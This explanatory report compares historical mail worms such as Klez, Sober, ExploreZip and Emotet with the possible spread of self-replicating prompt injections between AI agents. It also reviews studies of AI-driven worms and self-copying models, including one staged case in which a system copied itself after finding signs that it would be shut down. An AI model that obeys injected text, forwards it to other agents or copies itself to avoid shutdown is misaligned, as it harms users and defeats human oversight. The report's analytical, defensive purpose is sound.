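# Do AI agents spread harmful messages the way address-book worms did?

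## What are address-book worms, and what would the equivalent be for AI agents?

An address-book worm is a program that sends copies of itself, usually as email attachments, to addresses it finds on the computer it has infected. Once the attachment runs, the program collects addresses from the new machine and mails itself to them. Melissa reached about 100,000 computers in three days in March 1999, and Love Letter followed in May 2000. Klez and Sober, from the early 2000s, also forged the sender's name.

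An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading mail, sending messages or changing files. Such agents can now reach much of what address-book worms searched for. If a harmful message could get one agent to forward it to its user's contacts, and their agents did the same, the result would look much like a mail worm. How closely the two match depends on details that the word "worm" tends to leave out.

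The word "worm" is used loosely. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Many mail worms don't meet that definition. *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter from 2005, lists Melissa and Love Letter as mass-mailing worms that the user had to run, while Nimda, in September 2001, could exploit software flaws to start itself. The broader sense, which includes worms that need a click, is more useful here because many mail worms relied on a person to open the attachment, and the comparison with agents depends largely on whether software has taken over that role.

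### A mailbox assistant, and how text can mislead it

A language model on its own only produces text. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe how a surrounding program, called the scaffolding, turns the model into an agent. The scaffolding offers the model a set of tools, carries out the action the model picks, and returns the result so that the model can pick the next action. This repeats until the task is done. A mail assistant's tools might let it search the mailbox, look up a contact and save a draft.

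Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to answer the overnight mail, which includes a colleague's request to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The assistant reads the message, checks the calendar and drafts a reply accepting Friday at ten, which the user reviews and sends. The colleague's message steered what the assistant wrote, as the user wanted. An assistant that took no direction from incoming mail would be useless for answering it.

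Prompt injection exploits this through text in a message, page or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the name to the idea that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, could mislead the model by inserting instructions into the conversation. In a harmless version, one of the overnight messages is a newsletter that asks for a soup recipe at the end of every reply, and the agent adds a recipe to the note about Friday's meeting. In OpenAI's example, the user makes the same request to answer overnight mail, and the assistant sends the user's bank statements to an attacker.

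The soup recipe is a nuisance, but it does not spread. It would spread only if the agent's message also included the line asking for the recipe, and the agent receiving the message followed that line too. A self-replicating prompt injection makes an agent copy the injection into what the agent sends or writes. To spread, it also needs a multi-agent deployment, where several agents read one another's messages, within one organisation or across several. If the colleague reads her own mail, she gets an odd recipe, but it spreads no further.

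OpenAI compares prompt injection with the computer viruses of the early 2000s in terms of public awareness, but does not claim that injections spread the same way. As of November 2025, the company had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent.

### Four steps from one mailbox to the next

A hop is one transfer of a harmful message from an affected machine or agent to the next. Each hop takes four steps, which mail worms and agents carry out differently.

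1. Something acts on the message. With a mail worm, a person opens the attachment, or a flaw in the mail software runs it without a click. Either way the computer executes a program, and on a suitable machine the program does the same thing every time. An agent needs no attachment. It reads the text in the course of an ordinary task and treats part of it as an instruction. That outcome is less certain, because a model may follow a piece of text on one occasion and ignore it on another.

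2. The program or agent finds new recipients. Collecting addresses or names from a victim's address book, mailbox or files is contact harvesting, and worms varied in how they did it. ExploreZip, from 1999, took its recipients from unread messages in the inbox, then watched for incoming mail and replied to each sender with a copy of itself. An assistant that drafts replies is in a similar position. It may have a whole contact list available through its tools, but it does not need one, since everybody it answers is already a recipient.

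3. The sender looks trustworthy. Klez and Sober relied on sender forgery, which means putting a false name or address in the "From" field without access to that person's account. An agent has no need to forge anything. It works through delegated access, permission that a user gives it to act in the user's account, usually by way of a token that can be withdrawn. The message really does come from the colleague's address.

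4. The message goes out again. Many mass-mailing worms carried their own mail-sending software, which let them sidestep the protections in the victim's mail program. An agent can send only through the tools it has, and a person may stand in the way: OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email. The assistant in the example above saves drafts and sends nothing, so an injected line would also have to get past the user's eye.

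If any step fails, the chain ends there. In theory, finding recipients and gaining their trust should be easier for an agent than for the old worms, which had to search through files for addresses and disguise who the sender was. The first and last steps, getting the text followed and getting it sent, should be harder for an agent.

### Three things called "AI worms"

All of this concerns text that passes between agents, but the press also uses "AI worm" for malware that uses a language model to break into machines and for models that copy themselves to other computers. These uses are easily confused. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) is about break-in malware from the University of Toronto. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) applies the term to Anthropic's October 2026 work on self-copying models and credits Anthropic with first identifying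 the threat, though the Toronto paper had come out four months earlier.

The Toronto paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), describes a prototype worm built around a freely downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Older network worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching the flaws they exploited stopped them. The prototype uses its model to examine each machine and work out how to break into it. When it captures a machine with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model there, and weaker devices send their queries to that copy. The worm never uses an AI company's service, so no AI company can cut it off.

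The team ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Single break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

The test conditions favored the worm, since every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, none ran antivirus or active firewall software, and each could reach all the others. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls the result "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". That seems to describe what the team tested accurately, and Guan and colleagues concede that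 they did not measure how the worm would fare in a mostly hardened network. The worm was also slow compared with older worms, taking about five days to reach half the machines.

The prototype descends from worms such as Code Red, not Klez. In 2001, Code Red scanned the internet for vulnerable web servers and compromised about 360,000 of them. Worms of that type can spread to any machine that is reachable and flawed, regardless of who knows whom or whether a recipient trusts a sender. Guan and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They point out that in earlier experiments with self-copying prompts in email assistants, the model is mainly the target or the medium of the spread, whereas in their own worm it carries out the attack.

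Research on models that copy themselves began with a different worry, that an AI system might escape human control by starting copies nobody can find or switch off. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first successes in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The researchers gave each of two agents access to its own program files and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and told it to replicate. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate running copy in 5 of 10 trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 9 of 10. In an early run, an agent had copied itself from one computer to another, but all the trials the group counted took place on one device. In the group's March 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves to a target device they could access, including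 some with models as small as 14 billion parameters.

Neither Fudan experiment tested spread through a network of flawed machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the US group Palisade Research, describes an experiment in which AI models both broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. The researchers had deliberately planted security flaws in the target computers, Euronews (2026) reports. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the end-to-end success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

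In Anthropic's October 2026 report, Zhou and Freeman examined whether such copying needs expensive hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. In a separate test, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. When the worm used GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

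The test machines required no password. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the researchers' own software launched the programs and instructed them to spread. The Anthropic researchers agree with much of this. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they treat the result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

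Self-copying models resemble Klez even less than the Toronto worm does. The model itself has to be copied, which often means many gigabytes, and the receiving device needs enough memory and processing power to run it. The Fudan group had to use open models because a copy of an agent that calls a company's model over the internet still depends on that company's servers. A mailbox assistant of that kind can't copy its model to another device, but it can pass on a paragraph of text. The recipient's assistant, which is already installed and has access to another mailbox, provides everything else needed to spread it. So only text passed between agents follows the four steps of a mail worm. It spreads between people who write to each other, and it gets in because the recipient expects to hear from the sender.

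### Misled by an outsider, or acting unprompted

An agent can also send messages its user never wanted without an outsider's involvement. For example, an agent asked to sort out Friday's meeting might write to the whole department. This could look much like an injection to the recipients, but the message contains nothing that would make their agents write to more people, so the trouble normally stops after one hop. A mistaken warning might travel further if one agent after another judged it worth forwarding, but that would be closer to a rumour than to Klez, which carried its own means of copying. Limiting whom an agent may write to would restrain both over-eager agents and injected ones, whereas a filter that looks for injected instructions would do nothing about the over-eager ones.

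Some evidence, nearly all of it from staged settings, shows agents taking drastic steps that nobody directly requested. In one scenario from Pan and colleagues' 2025 study, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that humans meant to shut it down, then copied itself elsewhere. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, summarises a simulation in which agents attacked one another. The Palisade paper observes that specific triggers in the situation typically prompt such behaviour. It adds that the UK's AI Security Institute reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, although measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

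## How did Klez and Sober use people's contacts and trusted names?

Klez usually took a false sender name from the infected computer, so the apparent sender was often one of the victim's contacts. Sober sometimes did that too, but its best-known messages claimed to come from the police.

### Klez took both names from one computer

The first Klez infections date from the early morning of 26 October 2001, according to the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, which thought the worm came from China or Hong Kong. Klez.D, which followed in November, also searched the contact lists of ICQ, a chat program. F-Secure's *Klez.E* describes the January 2002 version, which shut down antivirus software and overwrote victims' files on the sixth of every second month. Klez.H, which caused most of the headlines, appeared in Asia on 17 April 2002 and had spread around the world a week later, according to F-Secure's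 *Worm:W32/Klez.H*. This version had no routine for destroying files, but it could attach one of the victim's own documents to the mail it sent, which sometimes exposed private papers.

Klez.E collected its recipients from the Windows Address Book and from ICQ. *The W32.Klez.E@mm virus*, a 2002 student paper by Mallon for the security training institute SANS, also lists web pages and text files stored on the computer as sources. The worm made a second random pick from much the same places to choose the sender. Its built-in mail software let it write any name in the "From" field.

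In May 2002, Peter Lemieux, who ran a mail server that was rejecting dozens of Klez messages a day, described one of them on an MIT mailing list. It appeared to come from one person and was addressed to a discussion list that Lemieux managed. But the Return-Path, a line at the top of the message, gave the address of someone else at a different internet provider. In *How Klez works*, Lemieux (2002) concluded that this third person's computer had the worm, and that the person's address book contained both the apparent sender and the list.

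Lemieux thought the Return-Path almost certainly named the infected party, though he warned that some senders can forge that line too. Lemos (2002), in the CNET report *Are you the Klez monster?*, called it nearly impossible to track down the infected users. The difference may depend mostly on who was looking, since an administrator could read the technical lines of a message, while an ordinary recipient judged it by the name in the "From" field.

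### The patch was seven months old

Some copies of Klez ran without anyone opening the attachment. Microsoft's mail programs used the Internet Explorer browser to display messages formatted like web pages. Every attachment carries a label giving its file type, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Fix for IE 5x Flaw* (2001) explains that when an attachment had one of certain unusual labels, the browser ran the file instead of asking the user first. The program could then do anything on the computer that the user could do.

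Microsoft announced the flaw in *Incorrect MIME Header Can Cause IE to Execute E-mail Attachment* on 29 March 2001, almost seven months before the first Klez infection, and offered a patch that corrected the browser's table of file types. Many people evidently had not installed it by the following spring. In late April 2002, Out-Law News (2002) reported a warning from the antivirus company Panda Software that the latest Klez variant ran as soon as the message appeared in the preview pane.

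The patch blocked only one of the two ways Klez infected computers. Dr.Web, a Russian antivirus company, notes that Klez could still infect a fully patched computer if someone double-clicked the attachment. Some of its messages were written to get people to do this. Klez.H, for example, sometimes posed as a free cure for Klez. The CNET report mentions only infection by double-clicking, and the published counts of Klez don't separate the two routes, so it is unclear how much the worm spread through the flaw and how much through persuasion.

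### What the Klez figures counted

On 17 May 2002, John Harrington of MessageLabs, an email service provider that scanned mail for viruses, told Lemos that Klez.H made up nearly one in every 170 emails, a figure that newspapers repeated that year. He said the company had seen 20,000 copies that day. At Love Letter's peak in May 2000, MessageLabs had received one copy for every 23 legitimate emails, so Klez was about a seventh as common in the mail. But a month after its release, Klez showed no sign of fading. Harrington suspected that the steady pace helped it, because hardly anyone had heard of Klez, while Love Letter was known to everyone.

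MessageLabs counted messages in the mail it handled, and one infected computer could send many, so the number of victims can't be calculated from the ratio. The NZ Herald still used the ratio to call Klez the most virulent email virus of all time. It also reported an estimate from antivirus firms that Klez.H had infected hundreds of thousands of computers within hours of its discovery. That estimate seems doubtful because Harrington described a slow, steady spread.

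Symantec, another antivirus company, counted the suspicious files that people sent in for examination. In late April it was receiving more than 3,000 Klez submissions a day, compared with about 1,500 a day at the peak of Sircam, an earlier worm, according to ITWeb's *Symantec tracks W32.Klez as one of fastest spreading viruses to date* (2002). Submissions depend on how many customers a company has and how alert they are, but both figures come from Symantec, so the comparison is probably sound as a rough guide.

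Several vendors first rated Klez.E a fairly low risk, and Mallon counted six different ratings for the worm. McAfee and Symantec didn't raise theirs until early March 2002, about seven weeks after the variant appeared.

### Sober needed someone to open the file

Sober began spreading in October 2003. HITB's *Sober worm may be slow, but don't be complacent* (2003) reports that McAfee knew of fewer than 20 affected corporate customers in the first days. The messages were in German or English, and some supposedly contained an antivirus update.

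Sober could not start automatically, as Klez could. In January 2006, after more than two years of variants, Microsoft (2006) stated that no known variant appeared to target a security flaw and that the worm relied on the user opening an infected attachment. With the late 2005 variant, the user had to open a ZIP file and then run the program inside it, according to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center's *FRAUDULENT FBI E-MAIL ALERT* (IC3, 2005).

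Sober looked for contacts well beyond the address book. F-Secure's *Sober.B* lists several dozen types of file that an early variant searched, including documents, spreadsheets, saved web pages and mail databases. The worm stored every address it found, then chose the language of each message by the ending of the recipient's address. Sober.B sent German messages to addresses in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Belgium, and English ones to everyone else. F-Secure's *Worm:W32/Sober.Y* shows that by late 2005 the worm had dropped the Dutch and Belgian endings and added addresses at GMX, a German mail provider. The method was crude, since a French speaker in Geneva would have got German, but it seems to have worked well enough. *Sober.p reaches new heights*, published on Securelist by the antivirus company Kaspersky, attributes some of the worm's success to the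 bilingual messages and notes that almost all variants hit Germany and its neighbours very hard.

Sober's false senders changed from one variant to the next. An archived guide, *Sober Worms*, explains that Sober.I either took a sender address from an infected computer or invented a "postmaster" address at the recipient's organisation. In February 2005, Sober.K disguised its emails as messages from the FBI, as IC3's *FRAUDULENT FBI.GOV SPAM E-MAIL* (2005) warned.

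The largest outbreak came that November, and the German police had partly predicted it. On 14 November the Bavarian police, who had been investigating Sober for a year, announced that a new variant would probably appear the next day and described the message it would arrive in. F-Secure's *NEWS FROM THE LAB* (2005) records that three variants appeared within hours, one matching the description. The International Herald Tribune's *German government warns of virus* (2005) reported that Germany's federal office for IT security also issued a warning on the 15th. Another variant began to spread on about 16 November. Around the 22nd the computers it had infected began sending out a further version, which posed as the FBI, the CIA, Germany's federal criminal police (the BKA) and Britain's National High-Tech Crime Unit, according to IC3's *NEW SOBER WORM EXPECTED TO HIT JANUARY 5, 2006* (2006).

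Antivirus companies gave the worm in this outbreak different names. F-Secure called it Sober.Y, Symantec called it Sober.X, and Microsoft and Sophos used the letter Z. *More Sober Variants*, a SANS notice (Ullrich, 2005), lists seven vendors' names for it under one shared identifier. This report calls it Sober.Y.

On the evening of 22 November, F-Secure raised its alert for the Sober variant to the highest level. Internet operators had seen several million infected emails within hours, and F-Secure called it the largest email worm outbreak of the year. F-Secure's software could detect the variant after an update on 16 November, so the worm was spreading mainly among people who had other protection, outdated protection or none. Sophos, whose monthly list the Computer Crime Research Center republished, said the worm accounted for 42.9% of all viruses reported to it. The mail-filtering company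 Postini quarantined more than 441 million Sober messages from 22 November on, though eWeek pointed out that this figure doesn't show how many computers sent them.

### Was the sender really trusted?

Klez drew names at random and had no information about who trusted whom. People often describe these worms as exploiting a trusted sender, but that overstates what Klez did.

Lemieux observed that two people in the same address book may well know each other, so the next target had a reasonable chance of recognising the forged sender. Suppose an infected computer holds 50 addresses. Twenty belong to colleagues who all know one another, and the other 30 to people who know nobody else on the list. If the worm picks a sender and a recipient at random, both will be colleagues about 16% of the time. That is far more often than if it paired random people from across the internet, and the method takes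 no effort.

The addresses that Klez took from web pages would have lowered the odds that a recipient knew the apparent sender, since a page can list people whom the computer's owner has never met. Mohn (2003), in *Can anybody explain this Klez Variant?*, answered a user who was puzzled that a friend had received a message carrying one of the user's old addresses. Mohn explained that the infected computer belonged to a third party who had both addresses saved, and that in the extreme case neither the user nor the friend would know that person. On an unpatched computer, the sender's name hardly mattered, because the worm could run before the recipient had decided whether to trust it.

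Sober.Y's police messages told recipients that the authorities had noticed something illegal in their internet use, and asked them to answer questions in an attachment. This method relies on trust in an office, or perhaps only fear of one, rather than on acquaintance, so it works equally well on every name in a harvested list. Its weakness is that the real office can issue a single public denial. The FBI (2005) did so on 22 November, saying that it does not send the public unsolicited emails of this kind. Klez's method lacked this weakness because no one could have issued a denial for the many thousands of private people whose names it borrowed.

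It is harder to tell how much the disguise contributed. F-Secure thought the fake police warnings were one reason for the worm's success. In eWeek's *Zombies Boost New Sober Variant*, Symantec instead attributed it to the very large number of computers that already had Sober and sent out the new version at the same time. They may both be right, since existing infections explain why so much mail went out on the first day, and the police story would explain why people opened it. But neither company reported how many recipients opened it, so any estimate of the disguise's effect is a guess. The worm's author reused the FBI disguise nine months after first trying it, which suggests that it had not failed.

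### The wrong people got the blame

Forged sender addresses wasted a lot of time because people complained to the wrong person. Symantec gave a hypothetical example, which NC State University reproduced for its users. Linda's computer is infected with Klez. The worm finds Harold's address there, puts it in the "From" field and mails itself to Janet. Janet complains to Harold, who scans his computer and finds nothing because it isn't infected, while nobody contacts Linda, the one person who could stop the messages.

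Antivirus software then repeated Janet's mistake on a large scale. Many organisations ran it on their mail gateways, the servers through which all incoming mail passes, and it automatically replied to the apparent sender of any infected message. Indiana University's *What is the Klez worm* describes the university's own mail system sending these warnings to whatever address was in the "From" field. That address had been fairly reliable when worms mailed themselves from the victim's own account, but Klez was designed to forge it. Receiving servers in 2002 had no general way to check the address, a problem that email authentication later partly solved.

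Fred Cohen, a security specialist at the University of New Haven, told Lemos that the defences' responses were multiplying the traffic, and that naming the wrong people also hindered the effort to contain the worm. Vincent Gullotto, who ran the antivirus emergency team at Network Associates, was sure that some out-of-office replies had started answering each other when Klez happened to pick a sender and a recipient who were both away.

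Individuals mostly lost time and suffered some embarrassment. Sid Rubin, a graphics artist in New York, told the NZ Herald of spending several days trying to remove Klez from a computer that never had it, after several warnings from Norton antivirus programs. Lemieux complained of long discussions with people who did not understand that an infected message could carry the name of someone who wasn't infected. Rob Rosenberger, who ran the virus-information site Vmyths, argued that alerts clog networks just as viruses do, and had yet to see any proof that the alerts helped. That criticism seems fair for alerts sent to forged addresses, though a warning that reached Linda would have been worth sending.

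Three years later the same thing happened to the FBI. Complaint calls swamped its field offices across the United States within two hours on 21 November 2005, according to the Saipan Tribune's *FBI warns of virus on fraudulently addressed e-mail* (2005). Ullrich relayed a reader's plea for administrators to stop their antivirus software from replying to viruses, and a rumour that the FBI's mail servers were struggling under the returned messages. Some gateways were evidently still sending these replies, even though Klez had already exposed the problem.

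In all these cases the accusation was false, and examining the accused person's computer could show that. When an agent writes from its user's real account, it is harder to determine who is responsible.

### How the outbreaks ended

It is unclear when Klez died out. People were still asking about it on security mailing lists in February 2003, although the remedies were well known by then. Microsoft's patch stopped the worm from starting automatically, Symantec offered a free removal tool, and some administrators, including Lemieux, had set their servers to hold back any message with a program attached. F-Secure lists no built-in stop date for Klez.H. The worm presumably faded as people patched, cleaned or replaced their computers, but that is an inference from the available remedies, not from a measured decline.

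Sober.Y stopped spreading almost overnight, largely because of its own programming. The worm checked the date against time servers, and from 6 January 2006 it was programmed to look for a file on certain free web-hosting sites and run whatever it found. The author had distributed most new variants this way. The download addresses changed with the date so that nobody could block them in advance. F-Secure had worked out how the worm calculated them in May 2005, and told the German police and the affected internet providers which addresses it would use. The company didn't make this public because it didn't want to alert the author.

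When the date came, the infected computers found nothing to download. Smith (2006), in *A sober New Years update*, another SANS notice, believed the hosting companies had already removed the malware from the sites. Thomsom (2006), in *Last Sober worm dropped off the radar*, wrote that the worm's author had held back from uploading any.

The mailing stopped at the same time, though accounts differ slightly on why. F-Secure said the worm stopped mailing once the date had passed, whereas Sophos, according to one mail administrator's summary, thought it would stop only if the download failed. The same administrator, Barton (2006), reported in *Sober* that viruses made up 72.8% of mail activity on his system on 5 January and 0.52% the next day. These figures come from one server, but others on the same mailing list also saw an abrupt drop that night.

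Few of the infected computers had been cleaned. Microsoft had added the latest Sober variants to its free removal tool in December, but Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure estimated in SC Magazine's *Don't declare victory over Sober yet* that at least tens of thousands of machines still had the worm. These machines had stopped spreading it but kept trying to fetch a file that did not exist.

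## What changed when attackers used real accounts instead of forged addresses?

Since Klez, mail systems have added three checks that make forging a sender much harder when both the sending and receiving systems use them properly. The checks do little against account misuse, or sending from a person's real account without their consent. The ExploreZip worm did this in 1999, before the checks existed, and another worm did it in 2017 without installing anything on the victim's computer.

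### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees one in the "From" field. Mail servers use the other, the envelope address, when they pass the message along. The envelope address normally survives in the Return-Path line, where Lemieux found the probable owner of a computer infected with Klez. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks that a receiving server can make.

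1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) concerns the server that delivers the message. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and sees whether the delivering server is on it. The "From" field plays no part.

2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) concerns the message itself. The sending side adds a digital signature linked to a domain, and the receiving server uses it to confirm that nobody has altered the text or the signed header lines on the way. A missing signature proves little, since some domains don't use DKIM.

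3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these results to the address that the recipient sees. The domain in the "From" field must match a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: "none", which expresses no preference, "quarantine", which usually means the spam folder, or "reject".

In Symantec's example, Klez infected Linda's computer and sent Janet an email with Harold's address as the sender. Today that message might pass SPF for Linda's provider, but the provider's domain would not match Harold's, so the message would fail DMARC. If Harold's domain had a "reject" policy and Janet's server followed it, Janet would never see the message or complain to Harold.

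DMARC protects domains, not individual senders. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, May 2026), points out that the checks do not validate the part of an address before the @ sign. If Linda and Harold worked for the same company, only the company's own mail server could stop one of them from sending as the other. DMARC also ignores the display name, the "Harold" that many mail programs show in place of the address.

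An SPF or DKIM pass means only that the domain's owner has authorised the use of the domain, not that Harold meant to send the message. An intruder in Harold's account sends through the right server, and the message gets a valid signature for the right domain. On a phishing email, a pass can even be evidence of a break-in. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied phishing emails that seemed to come from employees, and took a pass as a sign that the attacker had the employee's real account.

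### Many domains still don't block forgeries

In the measurements that Länge and colleagues review, fewer than 5% of domains used DMARC before 2019. By 2025 about half of the million most popular domains did, but less than 20% had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) similarly found valid records at 52.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in early 2026, up from 29.1% in 2023. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 scan of 5.5 million domains, in which 30.4% had DMARC and 12.8% had an enforced policy. These figures are probably lower because the scan covered more of the less popular domains, which adopt DMARC less often. All of these figures count domains, and a few large providers handle much of the world's mail, so the share of messages with protection could be quite different.

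Much of the recent growth seems to come from pressure by the big mailbox providers. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use all three systems, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. In November 2025 it began to reject more of the mail that breaks its rules. The rules don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which organisations use. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a similar requirement for Outlook.com from 5 May 2025. But Länge and colleagues note that a DMARC policy of "none" meets the requirement, so a company can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its domain.

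### ExploreZip answered people who had just written

ExploreZip, which appeared in June 1999, replied to its victims' incoming mail with copies of itself. NIPC's *Explorer Zip Worm* (1999), an advisory from the US National Infrastructure Protection Center, explains that the worm sent these replies using Outlook and the Windows functions that let one program send mail through another. The "From" field therefore showed the victim's own name. If SPF, DKIM and DMARC had existed, the replies would presumably have passed those checks.

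People had much more reason to trust a message from ExploreZip than one from Klez, because ExploreZip replied to people who had written to the apparent sender. Using a real account also had a drawback for the attacker, because a recipient who complained to the sender reached the person with the infected computer, who could do something about it.

The recipient still had to open the attachment, which is why CERT/CC (1999), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, first classed the program as a Trojan horse. CERT/CC later found that, once on an office network, ExploreZip could also copy itself to other machines through shared folders without anyone's help. It also emptied Office documents and program source files. On 10 June, NIPC reported damage to tens of thousands of computers at several major US companies. That early count doesn't separate computers infected by email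 from those infected through shared folders, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread depended on the replies.

### Emotet stole the conversation and borrowed another account

Emotet began as banking malware around 2014 and later became a delivery service for other criminals' programs. By April 2019, according to Kryptos Logic's *Emotet scales use of stolen email content for context-aware phishing* (2019), its operators had automated replies within existing email conversations. They aimed these replies mainly at the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan, and sent more generic mail to Mexico and South America.

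Cisco Talos' *Emotet is back after summer break* (2019) describes one such reply. Lisa and Erin, two aides to the mayor of a US city, were discussing advertisements for a ceremony. Emotet infected Lisa's computer and stole the contents of her inbox. Erin then received a reply in Lisa's name that quoted their real exchange and had an infected Word document attached.

Emotet sent the message from another infected computer in a different place, not from Lisa's account. It used an unrelated mail server and a login stolen from someone else. Emotet was therefore misusing one person's account to send mail under another person's name, combining the methods of ExploreZip and Klez. Cisco Talos advised readers to look for familiar names beside unfamiliar addresses. Such a message could pass DMARC, because the address belongs to a real account and DMARC does not check the display name.

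Over ten months, Cisco Talos collected 202,675 different username and password pairs that Emotet had distributed for sending mail. Three quarters of them lasted less than a day, perhaps because providers or owners noticed the abuse. The operators had so many logins that losing one made little difference.

Stolen conversations were useful but took effort to handle. They appeared in about 8.5% of the messages that Emotet tried to send in April 2019, and in almost a quarter after it returned from a summer pause that September. The process could be quick. In Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Case Study*, a computer was infected with Emotet at 16:31 on 3 September 2020, and three minutes later it was sending its latest email to the operators. At 18:22, the other person in that conversation received a forged reply whose headers pointed to a machine in Brazil.

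Both companies call these replies more convincing than ordinary spam, which seems likely, but neither says what proportion of recipients opened them. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 also warns that the forged name may belong to another participant in the conversation, whose computer is clean. People could therefore still blame the wrong person, as they had with Klez almost two decades earlier.

### The Google Docs worm needed only permission

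On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving what looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a Google Doc. The link led to an application that an attacker had registered with Google under the name "Google Docs". Gizmodo Australia explained that the sign-in pages really were Google's.

The application used OAuth, a standard system that lets people give an outside service access to an account without sharing their password. It requested delegated access that included permission to read and write the user's email. If the user agreed, the application sent the same message to the user's contacts, according to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017). CU Times' *Google Docs Phished Under OAuth* (2017) suggested that how the attack spread mattered less than the fact that it used no malware and did not require victims to type a password.

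Google ended the campaign within about an hour. According to Gizmodo Australia, members of Google's security team said on Reddit that the company removed the application 30 minutes after the first report. Google also took down the attacker's pages, updated its filters and revoked all the access users had granted.

Google said fewer than 0.1% of users were affected. Threatpost compared this with the billion active Gmail users Google had announced earlier, which gives a maximum of about one million. Other outlets reported that maximum as an estimate, and Gizmodo Australia even reported "over one million". Google promised to re-secure the affected accounts, which suggests it was counting people who had approved the application, not everyone who received an invitation. Even if the number was well below a million, the worm spread much faster than Melissa.

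In a statement relayed by Fordham University (2017), Google said that the campaign had used contact information and that an investigation had found no other data exposed. An application with permission to read mail could have copied whole mailboxes in the same hour, so the attacker's choices probably helped limit the damage.

The worm's dependence on Google made it easy to stop. Every victim gave the same registered application access to their account, so Google could shut down all the copies at once, whereas Klez and Sober had to be removed from each machine separately.

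### What hijacked work accounts achieved

Most misuse of real accounts is less dramatic than the Google Docs worm, which spread automatically. Ho and colleagues studied lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over an employee's account and uses it to send phishing emails, often to the employee's colleagues. The researchers, from several US universities and the security company Barracuda Networks, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They chose 23 of the organisations because they had already reported such attacks and picked the other 69 at random.

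The researchers combined attacks that people had reported with attacks their own detector found. The detector relied mostly on two signs: a link to a rarely visited site and an unusually large number of recipients. In the test months it caught 87.3% of the known incidents and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. Because real attacks are so rare, about three in four of its alerts were still wrong.

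The researchers found that 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations had sent 1,902 phishing emails to about 101,000 recipients. Of the 69 organisations chosen at random, 10 (14%) had at least one incident in the seven months.

Emails sent from a colleague's real account persuaded surprisingly few people. The researchers counted an attack as successful when a recipient's account began sending closely related phishing emails, usually within two days. Seventeen of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the takeover of at least 23 more. The median rate, apparently among successful attackers only, was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the best attacker's rate was one in 26. The 154 accounts wrote to 41,740 colleagues in total, so the overall rate was nearer one in 1,800.

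The 154 compromised accounts led to 23 new ones, or about 0.15 each, but an attack keeps spreading only if each victim leads to at least one more on average. These figures are probably too low, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They could not see takeovers at other organisations, or those where the attacker did not use the new account for phishing. Both the reports and the detector were also more likely to catch attacks with many recipients, so a careful message to three close colleagues could easily have been missed. Still, the true rate would have to be more than six times as high for the attacks to sustain themselves.

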